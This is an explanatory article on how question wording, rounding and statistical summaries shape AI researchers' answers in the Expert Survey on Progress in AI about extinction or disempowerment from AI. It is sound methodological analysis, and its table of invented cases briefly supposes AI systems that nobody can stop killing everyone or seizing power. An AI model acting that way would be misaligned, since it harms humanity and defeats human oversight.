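# How question wording and framing affect AI researchers' survey answers on extinction risk

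## The surveys, their extinction questions and the results

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire about the future of artificial intelligence. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, sent it to researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. Many of the questions are about when machines could fold laundry, write a bestselling novel or do every human job. The best-known results come from a few questions on how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or something comparably bad. The median answer to these has been 5% or 10%, depending on the question and the year.

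In 2023, AI Impacts asked one random group of researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause such a catastrophe by any route, and the median answer was 5%. Another random group got almost the same question, except that it named a single route, human inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues on the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Read literally, these medians make one route to the catastrophe twice as likely as all routes combined. That can't be right, because any extinction caused by losing control of AI is also an extinction caused by AI advances.

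Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) found the same medians, 5% and 10%, from only 149 and 162 answers, and suggested noise as one possible explanation for the difference. In 2023 the two groups numbered 1,321 and 661, and the medians were again 5% and 10%.

Sceptics argue that the survey answers are no evidence of how large the risk is, because they change with the wording of the question and nobody has a tested method of predicting human extinction. In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace concedes that the forecasts are unreliable but defends them as informative rough guesses, if only because they refute the belief that nobody who works in AI is worried.

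### Who runs the survey and whom it asks

Grace has led all four editions. Her co-authors on the 2022 and 2023 results include researchers at the University of Bonn and the University of Oxford. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund funded the project. The team registered its plan for the 2023 survey and its analysis in advance, which limits its freedom to choose a flattering analysis after seeing the answers.

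AI Impacts recruits its experts by emailing researchers who published papers in selected venues the year before. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two conferences, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Most machine learning research appears at conferences and not in journals, so their author lists are a sensible place to look for active researchers. For 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and one journal (JMLR), and it kept all six venues for 2024. It doesn't select by reputation, so students who co-wrote a single accepted paper are invited along with the heads of famous laboratories.

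For the 2023 edition, for example, the team collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 1,607 did not work. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a survey that the team expected to take about 16 minutes. AI Impacts extended the payment to everyone after a small pilot in which paid invitations had a substantially higher response rate than unpaid ones. After several reminders, 2,778 people had answered at least one question, and 95% of them finished the survey.

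The response rate is the share of invited people who took the survey. It has fallen with each edition since 2022:

| Edition | Fieldwork | Venues | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | June to August 2022 | 2 | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October 2023 | 6 | 18,459 (working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 6 | 19,874 (addresses) | 2,052 | 10% |

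The response rate among invited authors was somewhat higher in 2016 than in 2023, according to AI Impacts. The 2022 list is short partly because the team randomly split the authors with another group of surveyors and wrote to only half of them.

The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, which covered the results when AI Impacts released them in September 2026, 21 months after the fieldwork. The survey received 2,052 replies, but some invitations had gone to people outside the target group. After AI Impacts removed these people, 1,580 respondents remained.

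### Four questions about one catastrophe

The full questionnaire is too long for anyone to be willing to finish, so each respondent gets a random selection of its questions. Between 5% and 50% of respondents see most questions. This has caused some confusion, because a reader who sees that 655 of 2,778 people answered a question may conclude that the rest refused, when in fact they were never shown it. In 2023, on average, 96% of the people who saw a given question answered it, excluding demographic questions, free-text questions and follow-ups that depended on an earlier answer.

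AI Impacts selects questions at random partly to save time and partly to compare how people answer the same question in different words. Because each person's version is chosen at random, the groups should be similar in age, specialism and general pessimism, and the larger the groups, the more similar they should be. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the wording.

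Three of the four questions about extinction are versions of one another, and a respondent sees at most one of them.

The first, called here the general question, asks how likely the respondent thinks it is that future advances in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It sets no deadline and does not restrict how the outcome comes about.

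The control question uses the general question's exact wording for the outcome but changes the cause from AI advances to "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

The 100-year question adds "within the next 100 years" to the end of the general question. AI Impacts introduced it in 2023. That year about half of the respondents got the general question, a quarter got the control question and a quarter got the 100-year question.

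The fourth question, the outcome-list question, has been in the survey since the first edition in 2016, which included none of the other three. Respondents are told to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point. AI Impacts defines HLMI as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then consider HLMI's long-run effect on humanity and divide 100% among five possibilities. Two of them are good ("extremely good" and "on balance good") and one is roughly neutral. The other two are "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". People compare the probability given to the last option with the answers to the other three questions. In 2023 everyone received this question and one of the other three, so nearly every respondent was asked about catastrophe twice, in two different formats.

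AI Impacts added the general and control questions in 2022 to learn what respondents had in mind when they assigned probability to an "extremely bad" outcome. Extinction is only an example of that outcome, so a respondent might be thinking of something milder or worse.

A consistent person can't give the 100-year question a higher probability than the general one, because anything that happens within the next 100 years also happens at some time. The same holds for the control question, which covers part of what the general question covers. The outcome-list question is harder to compare with the others. It assumes that HLMI will exist, which should raise the answers of anyone who doubts that it ever will, and its worst category is less clearly defined.

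### Four terms for reading the results

Suppose five researchers answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 80%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean, or average, is 19.2%, mostly because of the 80% answer. If that answer rose to 100%, the mean would rise to 23.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) uses researchers' 2023 answers to the general question as a benchmark for the answers of AI models. The researchers' median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. Reports that AI researchers see a 5% or a 16% chance of catastrophe may therefore both correctly summarise the answers of the same 1,321 people, but neither figure describes a view that the field shares.

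A framing effect is a change in answers caused by a change in a question's wording that shouldn't matter. For example, in its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half of the respondents in how many years HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It gave the other half fixed numbers of years and asked for the probabilities. The two questions are equivalent, but the first group put the 50% point 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, lists effects like this among the known weaknesses of expert surveys.

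Answers to two questions can differ without a framing effect. People who give a lower probability to extinction within 100 years than to extinction at any time are sensibly answering a narrower question. The control question also names a different event from the general one, so a difference between those two would be reasonable, but the direction of the difference makes no sense.

Non-response bias is error that arises when the people who don't answer a survey would have answered differently from those who do. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 invited researchers, 300 think the risk is grave and 700 think it negligible. If a third of the worried researchers and a tenth of the others reply, the survey gets 100 worried replies and 70 unworried ones, a response rate of 17%. The median answer then comes from a worried researcher, although only 30% of those invited are worried. Inviting ten times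 as many people wouldn't help, because the two groups would still reply at different rates. The bias could equally run the other way, if worried researchers were less likely to reply. A response rate alone can't show whether ESPAI had this bias, which depends on who took part and why.

### The results

The table below lists the published figures by question and year. They come mainly from AI Impacts for 2016 and 2022, and from Grace and colleagues for 2023, though the 2023 mean for the general question comes from Kauk. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio and, for the median of the three versions together, from *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania.

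| Question | Year | People answering | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-list | 2016 | – | 5% | 9% | – |
| Outcome-list | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| Outcome-list | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General | 2022 | 149 | 5% | – | – |
| General | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| General | 2024 | – | 10% | 18.3% | – |
| Control | 2022 | 162 | 10% | – | – |
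| Control | 2023 | 661 | 10% | – | 51% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 655 | 5% | – | 41% |
| General, control and 100-year together | 2024 | 1,489 | 10% | 18.2% | 51% |

The 2023 shares in the last column are for people who gave at least a 10% chance. Grace and colleagues describe them this way in their abstract, but in the body of the article they write "greater than" 10%, which can't be right. If 51% of those who got the control question had answered above 10%, the median answer would also be above 10%, but it is exactly 10%.

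The 2023 puzzle also looks much smaller in that column. The medians for the general and control questions differ by a factor of two, but the shares of people who gave at least 10% are 47% and 51%. Because one share is just below half and the other just above, one median falls below 10% and the other does not. The four-point gap is still in the wrong direction, but it hardly suggests that one group of researchers was twice as frightened as the other.

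The 100-year time limit did the reverse. It left the median at 5%, the same as for the general question, but the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 47% to 41%.

In the outcome-list question, the median probability given to the extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the distribution of answers changed considerably. The mean rose from 9% to 14% and then returned to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023. In every survey, a large group gave very low probabilities. In 2022, a quarter of respondents answered 0%.

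The general question and the outcome-list question also produced oddly different means in 2023, even though everyone who got the general question also got the outcome list. The mean for the general question was 16.2%, while the mean for "extremely bad", across all respondents, was 9%. If anything, one would expect the "extremely bad" mean to be higher, because the outcome list assumes HLMI and allows for bad outcomes other than extinction and disempowerment. The difference doesn't appear in the medians, which were both 5%.

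In the 2024 edition, the median answer to the general question was 10%, double that of the previous survey fourteen months earlier, while the mean rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across the three versions of the question together, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

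## How thousands of answers become one median

In 2023 the control question's median was twice the general question's, and by December 2024 the general question's median had doubled. Both doublings badly exaggerate the change in researchers' worry, whether from naming loss of control or from fourteen months of AI progress. People estimating something this uncertain mostly pick a round number, such as 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50%, so the median tends to stay on one round number for a long time and then jump to the next.

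### Round numbers

ESPAI respondents could type in any number, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes, so the rounding in their answers was their own. That study asked an audience at Harvard an adapted version of the general question and had people choose from ranges, so the answer format limited their precision.

The published 2023 results for the general question show that answers cluster on round numbers. The median was 5%, so at least half of the 1,321 respondents gave 5% or less, and 47% gave 10% or more. That leaves at most about 3% of respondents for all the numbers between 5% and 10% combined. If people had chosen freely along the scale, many more would have answered 6%, 7% or 8%.

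Another clue is how Grace and colleagues report the spread of the answers. They give the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers scatter around the mean, and the interquartile range, which is the distance between the answers one quarter and three quarters of the way up the ranking. The last column below is an inference from their figures.

| Question | Year | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Interquartile range | Probable quarter and three-quarter points |
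|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 2022 | 5% | 15.7% | 22.1 | 19 | 1% and 20% |
| General | 2023 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 | 19 | 1% and 20% |
| Control | 2022 | 10% | 20.5% | 26.2 | 29 | 1% and 30% |
| Control | 2023 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 | 29 | 1% and 30% |
| 100-year | 2023 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 | 19.9 | 0.1% and 20% |

A range of 19 points with a median of 5% probably runs from 1% to 20%. Its ends could be any pair from 0% and 19% to 5% and 24%, but hardly anyone answers 19% or 24%, and 1% and 20% is the only pair that many people are likely to have typed. The same reasoning gives 1% to 30% for the control question and 0.1% to 20% for the 100-year question.

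Together with the range Kauk reports for the middle 90% of answers, this gives a rough picture of how researchers answered the general question in 2023. About a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less, half gave 5% or less, a quarter gave 20% or more, and around one in twenty gave 70% or more.

Respondents show the same habit on the outcome-list question. Grace and colleagues list the median probability that seven overlapping groups of respondents (people in industry, people in academia, people who studied in Asia and so on) gave to each of the five outcomes. Of these 35 medians, 32 are multiples of five. The median for "extremely bad" is exactly 5% in all seven groups, though groups with quite different opinions could all have that median.

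### How four points double a median

Suppose 53 of 100 researchers answer 5% or less and the other 47 answer 10% or more. When their answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the 50th and 51st are both 5%, so the median is 5%. If four of the people who answered 5% switch to 10%, only 49 answers are below 10%, and the 50th and 51st are both 10%. These four small changes double the median but raise the mean by only 0.2 percentage points.

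The real groups in 2023 were in almost exactly this position, with 47% giving at least 10% on the general question and 51% on the control question. Different people answered the two questions, so some of the gap could be luck in who got which. The usual yardstick for this is the standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces into an estimate. For the gap between these two shares it is

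√(0.47 × 0.53 / 1,321 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 661) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 percentage points. The gap is therefore about 1.7 standard errors wide. If the wording made no difference at all, a gap at least this wide, in one direction or the other, would still turn up in about one survey in eleven. (The control share was 51.4% before rounding, so the true gap could be anything from 3.9 to 4.9 points, or 1.6 to 2.1 standard errors.)

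Noise could explain the puzzle in the shares, but the difference in means is harder to explain that way. In 2023 the control question's mean was 3.2 points higher than the general question's. The standard error of that difference, calculated from the standard deviations in the table, is 1.2 points. A gap of 2.7 standard errors would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys. In 2022 the means differed by 4.8 points in the same direction, about 1.8 standard errors, but the samples were much smaller and AI Impacts was inclined to attribute the puzzle to noise.

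Mentioning human inability to control AI probably does raise people's answers, even though that is illogical. But it raises the mean by about a fifth, far short of doubling it. Much of the difference also seems to come from the higher answers, since the top quarter starts at about 20% on one question and about 30% on the other.

Two larger differences left the median unchanged: the six-point gap between the general and 100-year questions, which is about 2.4 standard errors, and the ten-point fall on the outcome-list question between 2022 and 2023, which is more than four and the clearest change discussed here. In 2022, another two points would have raised the outcome-list median to 10%, and headlines about the 2023 survey would then presumably have said that researchers' fears had halved.

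Grace and colleagues label their chart of these shares "10% or higher", which confirms that the shares include people who answered exactly 10%. The article's text mistakenly says "greater than", and the difference matters because 10% is one of the most popular round numbers. On the general question, the share of people who answered more than 10% could be anywhere from about 25% to just under 47%, depending on how many answered exactly 10%.

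Comparing a median with a share can also reveal errors. In an appendix, Grace and colleagues report that 71% of respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave more than a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, against 34% of those who had thought little. But they also report a median of 5% for the group that had thought more. If 71% of a group answers above 10%, its median can't be 5%. The 71% doesn't fit the overall total either, because if it were right, only about 20 of the roughly 970 remaining respondents could have given 10% or more. Unless the two tables define the groups differently, at least one of them contains an error, and the 71% seems more likely to be wrong.

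On the questions directly about extinction, the median was 9% among people who had thought more and 5% among those who had thought less. Medians rarely fall between 5% and 10%, because few people gave answers in that range. The 9% means that almost exactly half of those who had thought more gave 10% or more. Respondents who had studied in Asia had a median of 10%, against 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America. Without the share of each group that gave 10% or more, it is impossible to say whether this doubling reflects a large difference of opinion or a few answers that tipped the median from 5% to 10%.

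### From 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024

For 2024, Portfolio reports the share of people who answered at least 10% only for the general, control and 100-year questions combined. That share was 51%. The fair comparison is with the same three questions in 2023, when the share was just under 47% of 2,637 respondents, weighting each question by the number of people who answered it. Weighting the three questions equally would still give between 46% and 47%.

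The share therefore rose by a little over four points, about 2.7 times the standard error of 1.6 points, so the rise is probably not just chance. The mean across the three questions also rose, from 16.6% to 18.2%, which is roughly two standard errors if the 2024 answers were about as scattered as those of 2023. Either some researchers became more worried or more of the worried ones replied, but the mean rose by only about a tenth while the median doubled.

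The mean for the general question alone shows the same thing over a longer period, rising slowly from 15.7% in 2022 to 18.3% in 2024.

The new median is not very secure either, because the 51% is only one point above half and has a standard error of 1.3 points. If AI Impacts had drawn another sample from the same field that month, the combined median could easily have fallen below 10% again. The next survey may well report a lower figure even if researchers are no less worried.

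### Why the mean is three times the median

The general question's 2023 mean of 16.2% comes mostly from the top quarter of answers. If the lowest quarter of answers run up to 1%, the next quarter up to 5% and the third up to 20%, they add at most 0.25 points (a quarter of 1%), 1.25 points and 5 points to the mean, or 6.5 points in total. The top quarter must supply at least the other 9.7 points, so its answers average at least about 39%.

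A quarter of the researchers account for at least 60% of the mean, and the half with the lowest answers account for less than a tenth of it. If everyone in that lower half had answered one in a million, the mean would still be at least 14.7%.

This makes the mean sensitive to people who misread a question or don't take it seriously. If thirteen of the 1,321 respondents typed 100 instead of 0, the mean would rise by about one percentage point, while the median would barely move unless it was at a point where the sorted answers jump from one value to another. When the 2023 survey asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half as much funding, computing power or other inputs, Grace and colleagues found many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some people had misunderstood the question.

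On the other hand, most of the high answers are presumably sincere, and the median does not reflect how high they are. If every researcher who gave 10% or more had answered 100%, the median would still be 5%, even though nearly half the respondents would be certain of catastrophe. Someone who trusted all the respondents equally and wanted a single probability would normally use the mean. But the mean is a poor measure of the typical view, because at least half of the respondents gave less than a third of it.

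Neither the median nor the mean shows how small the lowest answers are. A 1% chance of extinction is 10,000 times as large as a one-in-a-million chance, but if the lowest quarter of respondents all changed their answers from the first to the second, the mean would fall by only about a quarter of a percentage point and the median would not change. The share of respondents who give at least 10% is more useful than the median for comparing two questions or two years, because it changes by one percentage point when one person in a hundred crosses that threshold. It misses changes that don't cross the threshold, such as a shift from 20% to 60%, so a second threshold helps. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave at least 25%, which was about half of those who gave at least 10%.

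Grace and colleagues use the mean to forecast when AI will reach a milestone. They fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, then average the curves. Averaging the answers to the general question gives 16.2%, compared with the more familiar median of 5%.

Adamczewski (2024) reworked the 2023 data in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a report on the timing of AI progress, and examined the judgements involved in fitting the curves and combining them. AI Impacts announced the report on 16 December 2024 in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The extinction answers need no curve fitting, because each respondent gives a single probability, but somebody still has to choose whether to combine them with a mean or a median. The report came with open-source code for analysing the survey, and the anonymised answers are public,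 so anyone can count exactly how many researchers typed 5 or 10.

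## What the questions ask about: extinction, disempowerment and loss of control

None of the ESPAI questions is about human extinction alone. The general, control and 100-year questions all include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the outcome-list question mentions extinction only as an example of something "extremely bad". A researcher who is sure that humans will survive could, without contradiction, give a high probability in response to any of the four questions.

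### Extinction, disempowerment and "extremely bad"

The AI Impacts questionnaire asks about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" but doesn't define disempowerment. The word "similarly" makes the standard demanding, because extinction affects everyone and nobody can reverse it. On a strict reading, humans would have to permanently lose all say over their future, perhaps by living under AI systems that keep a few of them alive in captivity. On a looser reading, it might be enough for people to hand so many jobs and decisions to machines that they could never take them back, even if most people lived comfortably.

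*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes something close to the looser version. According to the summary in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the risk may come from interactions between several social systems, each moving away from human influence and control. Whether a comfortable life without influence is as bad as extinction depends on a person's values as much as on their forecasts.

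Grace chose the wide wording on purpose. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she explains that she is interested in anything that would effectively be the end of humanity, not just scenarios where everyone dies.

"Extremely bad" is vaguer still, because it doesn't specify the kind of harm or whether the harm must be permanent. A respondent who fears a war that kills a billion people has to choose between this category and the next one up, "on balance bad". Most would presumably choose "extremely bad", although humanity would survive and might recover. The choice of category also depends on moral views, since someone who would welcome machines as humanity's successors could even count extinction as a good outcome.

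The table below applies the different wordings to six invented cases. Several of the verdicts are debatable, and respondents may well have disagreed about them.

| Invented case | Literal extinction | General question | Control question | "Extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system that nobody can stop kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists use an obedient AI system to design a virus that kills everyone | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
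| AI systems seize power and keep a few humans alive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People gradually hand all decisions to AI, can't take them back and live comfortably | No | Arguable | Arguable | Arguable |
| A dictator uses AI to rule the world for ever | No | Arguable | No | Probably |
| AI sets off a war that kills a billion people, and civilisation recovers | No | No | No | Probably |

### Why AI Impacts added questions in 2022

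The 2016 survey had only the outcome-list question, so respondents who gave an "extremely bad" outcome a 5% chance may have been thinking of mass unemployment or a bad war. Grace (2022) wrote in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that the levels of badness in that question "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", and that she added the general and control questions for this reason.

Their medians were 5% and 10%, which she took as evidence that respondents to the older question were "not just catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes". The new wording rules out most of the milder disasters, but it doesn't separate outcomes in which everyone dies from outcomes in which people survive but are disempowered.

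Grace also noticed straight away that the control question had the higher median. She called this weird and thought it might be due to chance. The difference in the 2023 means is harder to attribute to chance.

### Why loss of control can't be the likelier event

A person's probability that AI causes the catastrophe by any route is the sum of the probability that it happens through loss of control and the probability that it happens in some other way, so their answer to the general question should never be the lower one. Someone who gives 10% to loss of control and 4% to everything else, such as terrorists with engineered viruses, should answer 14% to the general question. Someone who also gives loss of control 10% but thinks it is the only danger should answer 10% to both questions.

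The same rule applies to groups. If every researcher would give at least as high an answer to the general question as to the control question, a random group asked the general question should have at least as high a mean and median as one asked the control question, apart from chance differences between the groups. In 2023, the control question had the higher mean. Unless that was due to chance, some researchers either reasoned inconsistently or understood the two questions differently.

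Respondents' worries suggest that the other routes matter. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Of these, 73% said that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share said so of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. A scenario much closer to the control question, in which powerful AI systems pursue the wrong goals and leave fewer decisions to people, came tenth when ranked by extreme concern. These ratings don't measure the probability of extinction, since a scenario can seem worrying because it is likely or because it would be terrible. Still, people with these worries had good reason to give a much higher probability on the general question than on the control question.

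### The conjunction effect

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a likely cause of the puzzle. People often judge a combination of events to be more probable than one of those events alone, which is called the conjunction effect.

In one experiment, some people estimated the chance that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than a thousand people within a year. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that killed more than a thousand people. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though the first question covered floods from any cause, including earthquakes.

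Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability partly by how easily they can picture an event or how well its parts fit together. A huge flood with no stated cause is hard to picture. Naming an earthquake as the cause makes the flood easier to picture and more believable, even though a flood caused by an earthquake is less probable than a flood from any cause.

Each person in the experiment judged only one version of the flood, just as each ESPAI respondent saw only one version of the extinction question. This makes the effect easier to produce. People who see both versions can notice that one contains the other, although many still make the mistake. People who see only one have to think of possible causes themselves. A researcher who gets the general question may think of two or three routes to extinction, find them all far-fetched and answer 5%. The control question describes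 a route that this researcher might not have thought of.

Expertise in machine learning might not prevent this. Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect among professional forecasters who estimated the chances of political events.

### Other explanations for the higher answers

Disagreement about what "disempowerment" means can't explain the puzzle by itself. The general and control questions use the same wording for the outcome, and random assignment should give each group about the same mix of strict and loose interpretations.

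However, the cause named in a question could change how people understand the outcome. Human inability to control AI is already a kind of disempowerment, so naming it may lead people to imagine a future in which humans are alive but powerless. A question that mentions "AI advances" and then "human extinction" may lead them to think mostly of everyone dying. If researchers think powerlessness is more likely than death, those who get the control question will give higher answers without being inconsistent, because they are estimating the probability of a different event.

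Respondents can also easily misread the control question as asking how likely a catastrophe is if humans can't control advanced AI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control and a 50% chance that this would end in catastrophe. They should answer 5%, but would answer 50% if they misread the question this way.

A small number of such mistakes could produce the 2023 results. If one respondent in fourteen misread the question this way and gave an answer 45 points too high, the mean would rise by 3.2 points, which is the whole difference between the two questions' means. If those respondents were otherwise typical, the share of people who gave at least 10% would rise by a little under four points, and the actual gap was about four. This doesn't show that anyone misread the question. AI Impacts had test respondents talk through the questions aloud, which should have caught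 a very common misreading but could easily have missed one that affects 7% of people.

Of these explanations, the conjunction effect has the best support, because Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated it in experiments of almost the same design. The ESPAI results can't establish that it caused the gap, since all the explanations predict a higher mean for the loss-of-control question. Two new versions of the question would help to tell them apart. One would drop disempowerment and ask about literal extinction, with and without loss of control as the cause. If the gap disappeared, the meaning of "disempowerment" would be the likely explanation. The other would name a different cause, such as engineered viruses. If answers were again higher than those to the general question, ease of imagination would be a better explanation than the meaning of "disempowerment", because a virus doesn't bring to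 mind a future of powerless survivors.

### What respondents had in mind

The 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire has two optional comment boxes after the extinction questions, one for how respondents interpreted the question and one for the considerations that mattered to their answer. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace reports that some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in their comments, and that a number of them described outcomes in the "similarly bad or disempowering" category. She adds that AI researchers commonly seem more concerned about problems other than human extinction.

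Grace concludes that it isn't clear how much probability respondents place on literal extinction, and that there is some evidence that the fraction is low. That evidence is thin, because she gives no count of the comments, and people uneasy about a question's wording have the most reason to comment on it. A respondent who mentions disempowerment may also think extinction is more likely. But there is reason to take Grace's conclusion seriously, because she has led every edition of the survey and is conceding a point that weakens the most dramatic interpretation of its results.

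The most widely shared worry in 2023 was false information such as deepfakes, which 86% of respondents thought deserved substantial or extreme concern. Fewer respondents (47%) thought the same about the prospect that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless. On a loose reading, that outcome might count as disempowerment if it were permanent.

Nobody can tell from the published answers how much of the probability was for literal extinction. A researcher who answered 10% may have meant 1% for extinction and 9% for disempowerment, or the reverse. Because extinction is one of the two outcomes in the question, a consistent respondent's probability of extinction can't be higher than their answer, and it may be far lower. The median answer to the general question in 2023 was 5%, so if respondents were consistent, the median for literal extinction was at most 5%.

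### Do similar answers mean similar outcomes?

The medians for the extinction questions were close to the median for "extremely bad" outcomes. Grace and colleagues write that this "might suggest" that most of the extremely bad outcomes people imagined involved extinction or similar disempowerment. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) contains an earlier version of the argument, based on the 2022 results. Its author guesses that much of the probability people gave to "extremely bad" outcomes refers to disasters on the level of human extinction.

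The reasoning would be sound for a careful person who answered both questions. If they gave 5% to extremely bad outcomes overall and 5% to extinction or disempowerment, they would have little probability left for other extremely bad outcomes.

The survey results fit this less well. The mean for "extremely bad" was close to the general question's mean in 2022 but fell far below it in 2023, although "extremely bad" is meant to be the wider category. If respondents had understood the two as nearly the same event, the answers should have moved together. The format of the outcome list may explain some of the difference, but then similar medians are also poor evidence that respondents saw the events as the same, since the format could equally have produced similar answers about different events.

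Researchers gave higher probabilities on the control question than on the general question, although the control question names a narrower event. This is another reason not to infer from equal estimates that two events are the same, since the estimates may not reliably reflect which event is wider.

A better test would compare each person's two answers, because nearly all respondents in 2023 answered both kinds of question. Even a perfect match would show only that people meant extinction or disempowerment by "extremely bad", not which of the two they had in mind.

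### How the event became "human extinction"

The researchers who ran the surveys sometimes shorten the question themselves. Grace's 2022 post describes the general question's result as the median chance of "human extinction from AI in general" and gives the full wording only in a footnote. Grace and colleagues' article on the 2023 survey presents the results under the heading "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?", but it prints the exact questions below the heading, and its abstract refers to outcomes "as bad as human extinction".

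AI Impacts was more careful when it announced the 2023 results on social media on 4 January 2024. Its post, which the news site DailyAI reproduced, gives a median of 5% or more for "human extinction or similar".

Some journalists kept that qualification. TIME (2024) referred to "human extinction or similarly severe outcomes", which keeps the severity but omits disempowerment. IFLScience, a popular science site, used a headline about AI that could "destroy humanity" but quoted the fuller wording in the article.

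The entertainment site BroBible dropped the qualification. Its article *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers Sets The Chances* opens by claiming that, according to over 1,500 researchers, superhuman AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. The 1,500 figure may come from the outcome-list question, where 58% of 2,704 respondents, or nearly 1,570 people, gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If so, the writer understated the researchers' worry by turning "at least 5%" into "5%", and overstated their worry about extinction in particular by turning "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" into just extinction.

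The same error appears in more specialised writing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a long overview of dangers from AI, describes the 100-year question's mean of 14.4% as "extinction risk", shortly before warning that different people use "doom" to mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Grace accepts that for many purposes the distinction doesn't matter, since both outcomes would be catastrophic. She thinks the short version can still mislead, because a reader who hears only "extinction" will probably think of killer viruses or hostile machines, and not of a society that slowly gives up its power to decide. In its report on the 2024 results, Portfolio explicitly told readers that the figures were not the probability of human extinction, because the question also covered a permanent and severe loss of human power.

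## Time limits and forecasts of when advanced AI arrives

The general and 100-year questions differ only in the time limit, so the vagueness of "disempowerment" affects both alike. In 2023 the median answer to both was 5%. Taken literally, these answers mean researchers expect no risk after 2123.

### What the time limit changed

The share of people who gave at least a 10% chance was 47% without the time limit and 41% with it. If the limit made no difference, a gap of at least six points would occur in fewer than one in fifty surveys.

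The time limit may also have lowered the smallest answers, since the 25th percentile was probably 1% on the general question and 0.1% on the 100-year question. The median stayed at 5% despite these differences because a majority of respondents gave 5% or more on both questions, as Grace and colleagues report.

The mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%, which implies that researchers, on average, put 89% of the risk in the next 100 years. The difference has a standard error of 1.1 points, so the true share could be anywhere from about three quarters to all of the risk.

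### When two answers of 5% are consistent

Nobody answered both questions, so the equal medians don't show that any individual was inconsistent. Rounding could also conceal a small difference in people's estimates, though it is less likely to conceal a large one. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% this century and 6% overall, for example, will probably answer 5% to either question.

Suppose AI has a 5% chance of causing the catastrophe in the next 100 years, and every later century carries the same 5% chance if humanity gets that far. The chance of catastrophe within five centuries is then

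1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23,

or 23%. It passes 50% after about fourteen centuries and keeps climbing towards 100%. Because the general question has no time limit, anyone who believed in a constant rate would have to answer it with something close to 100%.

A researcher who answers 5% to both questions must think the risk falls quickly after the first century. If the risk halves each century, 5% in the first century becomes 9.7% in total, which most people would round to 10%. If it falls by 90% each century, the total is only 5.5%, which most people would enter as 5%.

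The combined 2023 forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047 and, in Adamczewski's reconstruction of it, an 80% chance by 2110. Many respondents who expect machines to overtake people within a few decades may also expect the outcome to become clear soon afterwards. They may think that people will either lose control in those first years or learn to build AI systems that stay safe, in which case the following centuries would add little risk.

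But even if AI arrives early, a researcher should answer 5% both with and without a deadline only if they also expect the danger to end before the deadline. Terrorists could use AI to design a virus in 2200 as well as in 2060, and people might take several centuries to hand over decisions to machines. A researcher who worries about either of these should give a clearly higher answer when the question has no deadline.

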